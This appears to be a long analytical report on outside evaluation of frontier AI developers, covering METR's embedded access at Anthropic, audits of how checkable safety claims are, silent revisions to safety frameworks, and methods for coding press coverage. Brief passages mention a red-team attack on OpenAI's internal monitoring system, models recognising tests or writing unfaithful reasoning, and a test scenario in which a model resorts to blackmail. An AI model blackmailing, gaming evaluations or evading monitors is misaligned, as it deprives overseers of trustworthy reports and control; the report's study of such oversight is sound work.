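On 15 October, while METR was finishing the acceleration report, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies, and OpenAI has promised something similar. McCandlish stressed that the acceleration report began before this arrangement and was separate from it.

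Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators. The terms it gave METR for the acceleration report don't exactly match any of them.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | Who decides what the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| First tier (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Second tier | More information | The evaluator publishes without approval; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object in public |
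| Third tier (METR's embedded team) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | As in the second tier |
| The November acceleration report | Extensive internal data, with a few refusals | METR states its main conclusions freely; Anthropic can redact anything non-public |

The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Under first-tier terms, a published review shows only that Anthropic agreed to its publication. If no harsh review appears, readers can't tell whether SecureBio had no complaints or Anthropic declined to release them. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

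Anthropic gave up any veto over the embedded team's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can ask for redactions only in narrowly defined categories, which include customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. METR can say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. NDTV instead describes the same three categories as off limits to METR altogether. In that case, METR couldn't judge how important the material was or warn readers about it as it can with a redacted passage it has read.

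These terms limit redactions much more tightly than those for the acceleration report. If the categories are as narrow as the descriptions suggest, Anthropic could not have used them to remove an analysis of research bottlenecks unless the analysis revealed a model's architecture. The embedded team's first report on a commercially sensitive subject will be a good test of the new terms.

The negotiations had been difficult. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about limits on access.

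Companies do have some reason to worry about leaks. In August, METR disclosed that earlier in the year attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believed they had reached no sensitive information. But an evaluator that holds the secrets of several competing developers is an attractive target, and a serious breach at METR would probably end this kind of access for everyone.

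### Who chooses, pays and edits

People usually judge an assessor's independence by its finances, and METR does fairly well on that test. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must be independent of the developer, for instance by holding none of its shares and taking none of its funding. METR relies on donations and announced in August that it had secured about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it doesn't need an AI company's fees to survive.

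The free tokens METR gets from partner companies are still a benefit in kind, and a critic could fairly ask what they are worth. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. For the acceleration report, it used them mostly to analyse data.

METR's dependence on access is harder to remove than its dependence on money, because no donor can give it access to Anthropic's unreleased models. Experts quoted by Reuters raised a related concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. A developer can choose a reviewer whose judgement it already likes instead of pressuring one, and reviewers who hope to be picked again have a reason to be agreeable. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports similar worries among researchers and evaluators about publication limits and control over sensitive information.

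METR's record is the best evidence of its independence. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and Anthropic announced the embedded team five days before another harsh review came out. METR has also partnered with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, so no single company can exclude it from the field. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and published news of the weaknesses they found.

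This shows that METR criticises the companies that give it access, but it doesn't show which evaluators never got access or what they would have found, so the worry about selection remains. The November finding is also a weak test of METR's independence, because it wasn't unfavourable to the company. Amodei had already warned that AI was increasingly building its own successors, McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and investors were unlikely to be put off by news of rapid progress. METR's freedom to state its conclusions would have mattered more if it had found that Anthropic was exaggerating its speed.

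The embedded team's size is another limit. Six people can't read a meaningful share of the hundreds of millions of transcripts that Anthropic keeps, so they will depend on its search tools and on what its staff choose to mention. Anthropic has encouraged employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. What employees share may be more useful than any database, provided that those with something awkward to say believe the encouragement is sincere. Embedding also carries a risk, since people who share an office for a year tend to start seeing problems the same way. METR could reduce that risk by rotating its staff, or by having someone who has never worked at Anthropic review the team's drafts.

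Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's daily access but not its appointment, because Anthropic invited METR, whereas a bank doesn't choose its regulator.

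## Counting the published claims that outsiders can check

METR could question Anthropic's staff and read internal records before deciding what to believe. Almost everyone else has only the published documents, and in 2025 and 2026 several researchers tried to measure how much of those documents an outsider could check. A claim counts as checkable if outsiders can get the evidence needed to confirm or refute it, whether or not it is true.

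### How an audit of claims works

To audit verifiability, a researcher chooses a set of documents, extracts the individual claims, scores each one against a written rubric and reports the share that pass. Careful researchers add an interval for that share, but it reflects only chance variation in which claims were sampled. The researcher's own choices can shift the result much further.

The share of a developer's claims that outsiders can check can depend on how a researcher counts them. Suppose a developer writes that its model stayed below the danger threshold on all ten of its biology tests, and outsiders can rerun nine of them. The developer scores 90% if the researcher counts each test as a separate claim, but 0% if the researcher counts the whole sentence as one claim, because outsiders can't check all of it.

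It is also hard to decide what counts as a claim. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines statements that a compressed model (a smaller, cheaper copy) performs as well as the original. Six model cards from one publisher rested on the same evidence. Three made the claim in a sentence, two printed the two models' scores side by side without comment, and one made the claim only in a table cell. A rule that looks for written claims will miss some of these, so the study's total of 17 claims is a minimum. The missing claims come mostly from the least explicit sources, so vague writing can protect a publisher from a bad result.

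### Two audits with different questions

Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check*, collected 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and assessed whether someone could validate each one using only the information released alongside it. All six fields in the rubric concerned reproducing the claim. Of the 61 claims, 13 were directly verifiable (21%, with a 95% interval of about 13% to 33%).

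The sample is too small to rank the developers. It includes about five claims per developer on average, and if one of a company's five claims passes, the interval runs from about 4% to 62%. The sample also has fewer than four claims per document, while a long system card contains hundreds, so the results depend heavily on which claims the researcher picks.

Chaudhury found three main reasons for failure, and other reviewers had run into all of them.

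- Ambiguous wording: DeepMind's outside reviewers had to ask whether its safety case covered accidents or only scheming.
- An incomplete description of the test: readers could not tell how much of the gap between Anthropic's and METR's RE-Bench scores came from different ways of counting attempts.
- No access to what the developer used: nobody outside could repeat Anthropic's search for unknown flaws in real software.

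Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard aimed at these failures. It should work best on the first two, since a developer can fix them with clearer sentences and an extra page on methods. Fixing the third often requires the developer to hand over a model, or test material that would be dangerous to publish.

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* scored a larger sample, 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment, on a three-point scale based on OECD policy. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, where developers of all sizes share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs the same tests on many models. Overall, 38.1% were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated, with the rest in between. Safety claims did worse, at 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. This comparison is fairly informative because Mahule used the same scale throughout.

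Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the overall share, which is almost exactly what the textbook formula gives for 412 independent claims. But these claims came from only 92 documents, and a card that documents one claim badly probably documents others badly too. If claims from the same document had a correlation of 0.3, for example, the interval would widen to roughly 31% to 45%.

The 21% and 38.1% figures don't show that the leading labs are less verifiable than the rest of the field, because Chaudhury and Mahule measured different properties. Anthropic described the design of its Firefox test, counted the trials and explained which flaws the model had used, so a reader could fairly call the 72% success rate well supported, but no outsider without the model could check it. Conversely, a model card might give a score on a public test, with no details, for a model anyone can download.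 The card doesn't support the score, but a reader with enough computing power can check it in an afternoon.

The samples differ as much as the questions. Chaudhury focused mainly on frontier labs, whereas Mahule's Hugging Face cards cover a much wider range of publishers, and the HELM reports are not developers' documents. Even if both had used the same rubric, the choice of documents alone could have produced a difference between the shares.

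### What outsiders measure and what only developers know

Outsiders cannot establish some facts about a model for themselves, however clearly the developer writes. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares 186 developer reports released with new models to 183 later sources, 152 of which came entirely from third parties. It scores both groups on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, uneven performance across groups of people, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of data workers and content moderators.

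They found that developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and that reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and uneven performance more broadly and rigorously. But only developers can say with authority where their training data came from, what training cost or who moderated the content. In interviews, developers said they often gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped sell the product or a regulator required them.

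The finding that outsiders are more rigorous partly reflects how Reuel and colleagues built their sample. They searched for outside papers one subject at a time and kept only peer-reviewed ones. A peer-reviewed paper about bias will nearly always treat bias more thoroughly than a release report that covers the whole model. Reuel and colleagues also excluded joint evaluations with groups such as METR from their counts, because most of those concern other risks, such as biological weapons. The point about what only developers know doesn't depend on the sampling.

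Outside evaluators' own reports have gaps. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations. Each report received 0, 1 or 2 on nine items, such as assumptions, limitations and the evaluators' expertise. The average was 0.86. Reports did fairly well on what was tested (1.25) and badly on what access and resources the evaluators had (0.35). They did worst on integrity, meaning how evaluators were selected and paid (0.15).

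Seven of the 20 reports came from METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Those seven averaged just under 1, compared with 0.8 for the developers' reports, but all seven scored zero on integrity. Only three reports scored above zero on it, all of them from developers. So readers of the outside evaluations could not learn from them who had chosen the evaluator or on what terms, which is what critics of these arrangements most want to know. METR's 2026 publications disclose far more about its terms of access.

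Staufer and colleagues scored only how thoroughly each report described the evaluation, so an evaluator who admitted that nobody had reviewed the work, and justified this, would get full marks for review.

### Promises that change between versions

METR and Stein-Perlman had each compared an older document with a newer one and found that Anthropic had dropped a statement. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) applied the same method systematically to developers' safety frameworks.

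Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks, along with each developer's account of what it had changed, and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope or threshold, who is responsible, how strongly the commitment binds, what the company will disclose, or what happens as a result. Zhu then considered whether someone reading only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

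| Developer's account of a material change | Strict measure | Lenient measure |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the commitment, or its type, and the direction of the change | Announced | Announced |
| Identifies the commitment, or its type, but not the direction or substance | Silent | Announced |
| Doesn't mention it | Silent | Silent |

By the strict measure, 64% of material changes were silent (95% interval 59–69%), and by the lenient measure 30% were. Developers clearly announced a little over a third of the changes, mentioned another third vaguely, and left out the rest. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Weakenings were silent 70% of the time, compared with 52% for strengthenings.

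When a large developer materially changes its framework, California's SB 53 currently requires it to publish the new text with a justification within 30 days. The justification can be general and doesn't have to list the changes, but Zhu argues that outsiders can check a revision only if the developer lists them. The number of separate items in a developer's account mattered more than its format, since the share of changes the account didn't mention fell as the number of items rose.

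Anthropic's disclosures show both good and bad practice. Since version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it has published a marked-up comparison with every revision, so readers can find every change. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found five material changes, all visible in the marked-up text. Two of the five would have counted as silent under the strict measure if Anthropic had published only its summaries. For its Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic published a list of changes across four versions but withdrew the three earlier texts, so readers can't verify the list. xAI published no account of its four revisions. Zhu also found nine files that developers had replaced with altered text under the same web address or version label.

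These percentages depend on Zhu's rules and on one person's judgement. When a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened, which raises the three-quarters figure. An AI system based on Claude did the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and reclassified 46 changes from silent to partly announced. Zhu wrote that these revisions went against the strict finding, but under the paper's formula they lower only the lenient rate. Judging by the width of the interval, there were roughly 350 material changes, so the 46 reclassifications probably lowered the lenient rate by about 13 points.

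The main strength of Zhu's work is that others can check it. Zhu released the collected texts, the coding and the scripts, which is more than most developers offer for their own claims. Anyone who doubts a decision can look up the two passages and the developer's account.

### Scores for the amount disclosed

Better-known rankings mostly reward developers for how much they disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, scores developers on 100 indicators, on topics from training data to how customers use the model. The developers supply much of the information themselves. The average score in the 2025 edition was 40 out of 100. Zhu notes that scores improved at first but have since declined.

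In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) automated a similar exercise. Their software searched the web for documentation of 50 models, and three language models voted on whether each topic was covered in detail, mentioned or absent. The run cost less than $3. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the commitments in 12 developers' frameworks against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a panel of experts graded nine companies using public material and anything the companies chose to send.

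| Score | What earns marks | Who decides | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosing each of 100 items | Researchers, partly using developers' answers | Average of 40 out of 100 |
| Mamirov and colleagues | Detailed public documentation, with safety topics weighted most heavily | Three language models, by majority | About 80% for the leading labs, under 60% for most others |
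| Stelling and colleagues | Commitments on 65 weighted criteria | Staff of SaferAI, a nonprofit | 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), median 18% |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practice in six areas, one of them information sharing | Seven experts | C+ for Anthropic, C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral |

xAI's results show how little these scores have in common. Mamirov and colleagues put it among the leaders, with about 80%, while the Future of Life Institute's panel failed it. The two assessments were more than six months apart, but the bigger difference is in what earned marks. xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 dealt at length with dangerous uses, and Mamirov and colleagues gave weapons risks and cyber risks five points each out of 100, among their highest weights. The panel also judged the company's governance and its plans for controlling far more capable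 systems.

A language model looking for detail and a researcher ticking off 100 items can both score a disclosure without deciding whether its statements are correct. A developer that published a long but inaccurate account of its hallucination tests would get full marks from Mamirov and colleagues. Their paper also has the kind of mistake that a reader can catch in a system card. It describes a framework of 23 subsections, but its table lists 36, with weights that add up to 100.

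Their most useful result is about what developers leave out. The 50 models lost 148 of the 200 points available for documenting deceptive behaviour (four per model). A verifiability audit would miss these omissions because it samples only the claims developers make, so the two kinds of measurement complement each other.

A model can also be open in one respect and not in another. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) applies 24 of the Transparency Index's requirements, all about the first and largest stage of training, to 41 model releases. Models whose weights anyone can download met 5.2 requirements on average, while releases that also gave outsiders what they needed to reproduce the model met 16.1. Outsiders can test the first kind of model as much as they like and still know almost nothing about its training data.

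The expert panel can go beyond counting. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, ahead of Anthropic, because OpenAI had a broader set of tests and a wider range of outside testers. According to Axios, the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, which fits Zhu's finding that most revisions weaken something. But the panel's judgement is harder to retrace than Zhu's coding or that of Stelling and colleagues, who published a quotation and a reason for each of their 780 scores.

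Grades also depend partly on whether a company cooperates. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a syndicated AFP story, reports that Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey. These four include all three companies with failing grades. They may have had little to report, or the panel may have known less about them, and readers can't tell which from the grades. Mistral objected that the framework doesn't suit a company that releases open models. The story is also inconsistent about DeepSeek's rank, placing it behind xAI, which came seventh, and then listing it as fifth a few paragraphs later.

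In the 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The article warned readers not to treat the scores as certificates that a particular model is safe. With seven graders and six broad subjects, the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind may not mean much.

### From checkable to checked

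Outsiders with only the public documents can independently assess only verifiable claims, and even those may go unchecked for years. Anthropic published the 4.4% Firefox result in a chart that anyone could read, but Wiblin still repeated the 72% figure.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined more than 100,000 published test results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of those differences will come from legitimate choices of method, but they still suggest that checking a result with a second measurement often produces a different figure.

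Missing detail is part of the obstacle. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt or the limit on answer length. When a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of these settings and developers none. *Evaluation Cards* relies on automatic collection, so its records may lack some settings that developers mentioned in a long PDF.

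In the earlier worked example, a careful reviewer's silence about a claim lowered its chance of being false from 10% to about 4.5%. If the reviewer can check only 21% of the claims, Chaudhury's figure, and false claims are no more common among the rest, silence about a randomly chosen claim lowers its chance of being false only to about 8.9%. If developers are vaguer where their evidence is weaker, readers can infer even less from the reviewer's silence.

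Developers can't make every claim publicly verifiable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that public transparency alone cannot close the gap in trust, because many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret. It proposes rigorous third-party verification with deep, secure access, much like METR's work at Anthropic. Independent reviewers can then assess claims that fail Chaudhury's test, as METR did with claims the public could not have examined, but the public has to be able to judge the reviewers.

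*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which deals with rules about training data, concludes that existing privacy and consumer protection agencies probably lack the expertise to investigate misleading disclosures. It recommends that lawmakers not require disclosures that nobody can verify unless they also set up a process for verifying them. *Don't Trust the Process* discusses cryptographic and statistical methods for checking companies' claims, and warns that verifiability can undermine accountability. For instance, a proof that a company ran a test correctly could reassure people who never considered whether it was the right test.

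A company could also raise its verifiability score without becoming easier to hold to account. The 2024 Claude 3.5 addendum contained many exam scores on public tests and one page on safety. If an auditor had extracted 20 exam scores that outsiders could reproduce and one claim about catastrophic risk that they could not check (invented counts), the document would have scored 95%. Adding ten more exam scores would raise that to 97% without making the most important claim any easier to check. Auditors could report safety claims separately, as Mahule did, or weight claims by how much depends on them, though the weights would be another judgement open to dispute.

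Most of these judgements come from very few people. Chaudhury and Mahule each wrote alone, and Zhu had no second human coder, which leaves it unclear how far different readers would agree about the same claim. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) is unusually frank about this limitation. Its two scorers rated Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from 1 to 5 on how well they disclose whether outsiders can monitor a model's written reasoning. Only the scores 1 and 5 had written definitions, so the scores in between reflect the scorers' own judgement. The scorers consulted other researchers but had no one score the companies independently. They recommend that evaluators inside the companies repeat the exercise with access to more than the public documents.

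## Measuring whether experts interpret a disclosure or repeat it

Chaudhury's and Mahule's scores describe documents and can't show what readers do with them. Nobody appears to have published a study of how often expert commentators check a frontier developer's claims before passing them on. One podcaster repeated Anthropic's 72% success rate for Firefox attacks, while one forum critic went back to the card to find the conditions behind that figure. These examples show that experts do both, but not how often.

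The closest measurement is from 2018, when the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. The Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reports that nearly 60% of the articles focused on industry products, announcements and initiatives, and that coverage frequently amplified self-interested assertions about AI's value. Its *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* adds that 33% of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia. These figures show who set the agenda and whom reporters consulted, but not whether reporters checked anything, since an article about a product launch may harshly criticise the product. By this measure, most of what people wrote about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 would count as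 led by industry, whether or not the writers believed Anthropic.

Other studies measure opinions. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) tracked Reddit posts around model releases and found that positive sentiment rose by 5.3 points and negative sentiment fell by 10.5 when Claude 4 came out, mainly because users liked the programming tool that came with it. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) asked 400 people how well current transparency practices reflect their needs. About 53% of people who build AI products and 49% of policymakers answered "very well", against 28% of ordinary users. But a policymaker can be very satisfied with a system card without questioning it, so these answers don't show whether experts interpret disclosures or repeat them.

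*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. In a pilot, Navaie searched ten alignment papers for any mention of an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack test of the central claim, and found none. With only ten papers, the true share that mention such a check could be as high as 28%. These were also research papers, most of which have far fewer readers than a frontier system card.

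Researchers who study health news have worked on a similar problem for more than a decade, and most of their methods would transfer.

### Coding claims one at a time

In claim coding, a researcher lists the claims in a system card, reads a commentary on it, and marks what the commentator did with each claim. The examples here are invented and concern a card in which a company reports that a model stayed below the company's danger threshold in biology.

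| Code | Example |
|---|---|
| Restated | "The model is below the danger threshold in biology." |
| Qualified | "It is below the threshold, though the company hasn't published the threshold." |
| Contradicted | "It beat the experts on most tests, so it has probably crossed the threshold." |
| Added | "We gave it a harder version of the virology test, and it still beat the experts." |

Coders can easily confuse restating with qualifying. When TechCrunch explained that Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenario to make blackmail a last resort, it was repeating Anthropic's own caveat. Marking that as "qualified" would credit the reporter with a doubt that came from the developer. So the coder has to check each caveat against the card and use "qualified" only for those that aren't there.

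The four codes also have no place for a commentator who makes a claim stronger, as Wiblin did when he turned "nearly all" of Anthropic's tests into all of them. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) handles this by placing statements about cause on a seven-step scale. Saying wine "is associated with" cancer is weaker than saying it "might increase" the risk, which is weaker than saying it "increases" the risk. A scale for AI could run from "succeeded once in ten attempts" through "can" to "reliably does". With too many steps, though, a coder could record a shift that readers wouldn't notice. A later replication, *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019), cites evidence that readers don't consistently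 distinguish the steps in the middle.

A commentator who restates a claim may still have checked it. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusions in all four of its reviews, and a coder who looked only at the conclusions would mark them all as restated. Coders therefore need a second mark for what the commentator did before agreeing. A critical reader will often do some of the following:

- ask whether the conclusion follows from the results, as Stein-Perlman did with the 2025 cards;
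- question whether the assumptions are realistic, and whether they fit research from outside the company;
- consider other explanations for a reassuring result, such as a model recognising the test, or writing out reasoning that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer;
- hunt for plain errors, such as a chart that contradicts the paragraph under it;
- ask the people who designed a test what they make of the score;
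- find out whether the company tested the version it released or an earlier one.

These marks will undercount careful reading, because someone who checks a claim and finds nothing wrong often doesn't mention it. A commentator can also earn a mark just by mentioning that models recognise tests, which by now takes no thought. I would trust the marks more if coders gave them only to commentators who connect the doubt to a particular result.

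Two people should code the same commentary separately, because the codes call for judgement. Suppose each of them marks 40 claims as restated or not (all the numbers are invented). Coder A marks 22 as restated, coder B marks 24, and they agree on 34 of the 40, or 85%. Some of that agreement is luck. If they had handed out the same numbers of marks at random, both would have chosen "restated" for 0.55 × 0.60 = 33% of the claims and "not restated" for 0.45 × 0.40 = 18%, so they would have agreed on 51%. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got from luck towards perfect agreement:

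κ = (0.85 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.69

Sumner and colleagues reached an average kappa of 0.88. For *Evaluation Cards*, by Reuel and colleagues, two reviewers sorted 730 recommendations with a kappa between 0.865 and 0.895. Navaie reports 0.79 for a rubric applied to eight alignment papers. A kappa of 0.69 would be lower than any of these but probably usable. With only 40 claims, though, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.47 to 0.92, so the coders would need many more claims to know how good their definitions were.

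The raw 85% agreement can be badly misleading. Suppose nearly all the commentary is restatement and each coder marks 37 of the 40 claims as restated. They could agree on 34 claims, but random marking at those rates would give 86% agreement, so kappa would be about −0.08. The coders would not have agreed on any of the questioned claims, which are what they were looking for. Coverage in the first days after a launch may well be mostly restatement like this.

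Coding is also slow. Sumner's team needed three to four hours for each set of a journal article, its press release and the resulting news, or roughly 1,400 to 1,850 hours for the whole study. To judge causal claims, they read only the title and first two sentences of each release and news story, where journalists put the main point. Coding a 319-page system card would need similar limits. Researchers should choose a few dozen claims before reading any commentary, or they will tend to pick the claims that people argued about.

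### Counting shared words

Software can compare texts much faster by counting the runs of words they share. For example, the invented claim "The model did not cross the danger threshold in any of its tests" has 13 words and so 11 overlapping runs of three.

| Commentator's sentence | Runs shared | What the commentator did |
|---|---|---|
| "Every evaluation showed the system falling short of the level that would count as dangerous." | 0 of 11 | Restated the claim |
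| "The model did not cross the danger threshold in most of its tests." | 8 of 11 | Changed its meaning |
| "The company writes that the model did not cross the danger threshold in any of its tests, but it never published the threshold." | 11 of 11 | Criticised it |

The measure gets all three cases wrong. It misses the paraphrase, barely changes its score for a one-word edit that implies the model crossed the threshold in some tests, and gives its highest score to the critic, who quoted the claim to attack it. Mowshowitz quotes at length, so his reviews would look like some of the least independent commentary on any card. Newer software that compares meanings would catch the paraphrase, but it might well treat two sentences that differ only in "any" and "most" as nearly the same.

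Measuring text overlap works better for finding copies among the commentators. A simple search would have revealed that two of Newport's pieces of evidence against Anthropic were the same experiment. SAN's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* suggests that readers open three news sites after the next big model release and predicts that the stories will look familiar. Counting the phrases the stories share would test that prediction in an afternoon. A low count would not rule out repetition, since three reporters can rewrite the same launch post in their own words.

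### From press release to news story

Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the journal articles behind them and 668 news stories. They looked for releases and stories that went beyond the article by giving stronger advice, overstating a correlation as a cause, or drawing conclusions about people from research on animals, cells or simulations. Each kind of exaggeration appeared in 33% to 40% of the relevant releases. Bratton and colleagues repeated the analysis with releases from 2014 and 2015.

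| Share of news stories that exaggerated | 2011: release exaggerated | 2011: release did not | 2014–15: release exaggerated | 2014–15: release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| People from animal or laboratory studies | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

For causal claims and animal studies, news followed the release closely both times. When a 2011 release overstated a cause, 19% of the stories didn't, so reporters corrected the release in at most 19% of cases, by checking the article or reconsidering the claim. For animal studies, the figure was 14%. A story that matched an accurate release is less informative, because a reporter could have got the same result by copying it.

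The finding about advice did not hold up. Bratton and colleagues suspected that their definition was the cause, because it counted any advice missing from the journal article as exaggeration. A reporter covering a study that linked chocolate to better health might sensibly warn readers not to eat too much, and the coders would have coded that warning as exaggeration. The "added" code for AI commentary has the same weakness, since it would group useful background with new evidence.

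These comparisons can't show that the releases caused the exaggeration, because everyone may tend to exaggerate some topics. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) therefore ran a trial with nine press offices, reported in *Claims of causality in health news*. They randomly assigned 312 press releases to receive suggested changes (wording that matched the strength of the evidence, an explicit statement about cause, or both) or a trivial synonym change. Then they coded 2,257 news items without knowing which group each came from.

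The randomised comparison found very little difference. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when Adams and colleagues had tried to align the release with it and 52% when they hadn't. For the main claims, the figures were 62% and 60%. When the researchers grouped releases by their final wording, headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release did and 32% when it didn't. This larger gap can't be attributed to wording alone, because press officers who choose careful wording may differ in other ways. The randomised gap is probably too small, because most of the control releases already had careful wording and press offices accepted only about three in five of the researchers' suggestions.

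*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that overstated causal claims became less common in press releases after the 2014 study, which had attracted a lot of attention from press officers. The press offices may have changed because people were watching. Counting exaggerations may therefore be one way to reduce them, though this effect would complicate a second measurement.

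For AI, the system card could stand in for the journal article and the launch post for the press release. The method would have caught at least one known gap, in which Anthropic's launch post for Mythos 5 compared the model's alignment only with Opus 4.8, while the card's summary rated it slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview. Coders would have to record both overstatement and understatement of risk, since reporters made the blackmail test sound more alarming than Anthropic had, and commentators can also make a model sound safer than its card does.

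A company's own disclosure is a weaker baseline than a journal article. The article has at least been through peer review, and Sumner and colleagues still warned that many articles exaggerate. The company writes both the card and the launch post. A reporter who accurately repeated the public version of Anthropic's August risk report would score as perfectly faithful, even on research speed, where the private version was less reassuring.

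### Giving readers different documents

Experiments avoid much of this by controlling what people read. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, tested a one-page summary of an AI system's risks and benefits against a longer report with the same content. Their 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who roughly matched the US population. Each did the task twice, with the card for one fictional system and the report for another. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a car park camera that reads number plates.

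Participants wrote an email of 50 to 250 words arguing for or against the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used, and agreed 85% of the time before discussing the rest. Emails written with the card averaged 3.33, and those written with the report averaged 2.12. The card also saved compliance experts about two and a half minutes out of ten.

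The result is large, but it doesn't measure independent judgement. Emails scored highly for being specific, making a clear recommendation and using varied arguments about risks, data, benefits and safeguards. A participant could do very well by copying all of these from the card, and would get no particular credit for doubting its accuracy figures. One developer complained that the card was so simple that "there may be something missing in the big picture", which would be among the best answers in a test of critical reading. The two raters had also helped to write the study, and their 85% agreement on a five-point scale can't be converted into a kappa without knowing how often they gave each score.

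Bogucka and colleagues also did not vary how much the developer disclosed, because the report covered the same content as the card at greater length. Their finding is about presentation, but it suggests that a long system card could make readers' arguments worse even if every added page were useful. They also cite an earlier test in which people found longer model cards harder to understand, though the short version slightly lowered their trust in the AI.

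Varying the detail creates another difficulty, which *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates. In that experiment, people and AI models chose between a safe and a risky option and could open cards with further information. Most of the added facts counted against the risky option, for instance that it would take longer or have more side effects. Opening cards could therefore push someone towards the safe option, apart from any effect of the wording, which the experiment was meant to measure. Likewise, adding the 4.4% result to an account of the Firefox test makes the account longer and also makes the model look weaker. If readers then became more sceptical, it would be unclear whether the amount of detail or its content was the cause.

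### A test of whether detail helps

The easiest test compares well and poorly documented claims within a single card. This holds the developer, release date and surrounding news constant, and researchers can code existing commentary. Anthropic documented Mythos Preview's alignment at much greater length than its security skills, and Wiblin challenged the alignment claims but restated the security ones. We would expect this if detail helps experts interpret claims. But he may know more about alignment, and developers don't choose at random what to document. Anthropic had to withhold most of its security findings, so the claims with the least published evidence were also the hardest for outsiders to check.

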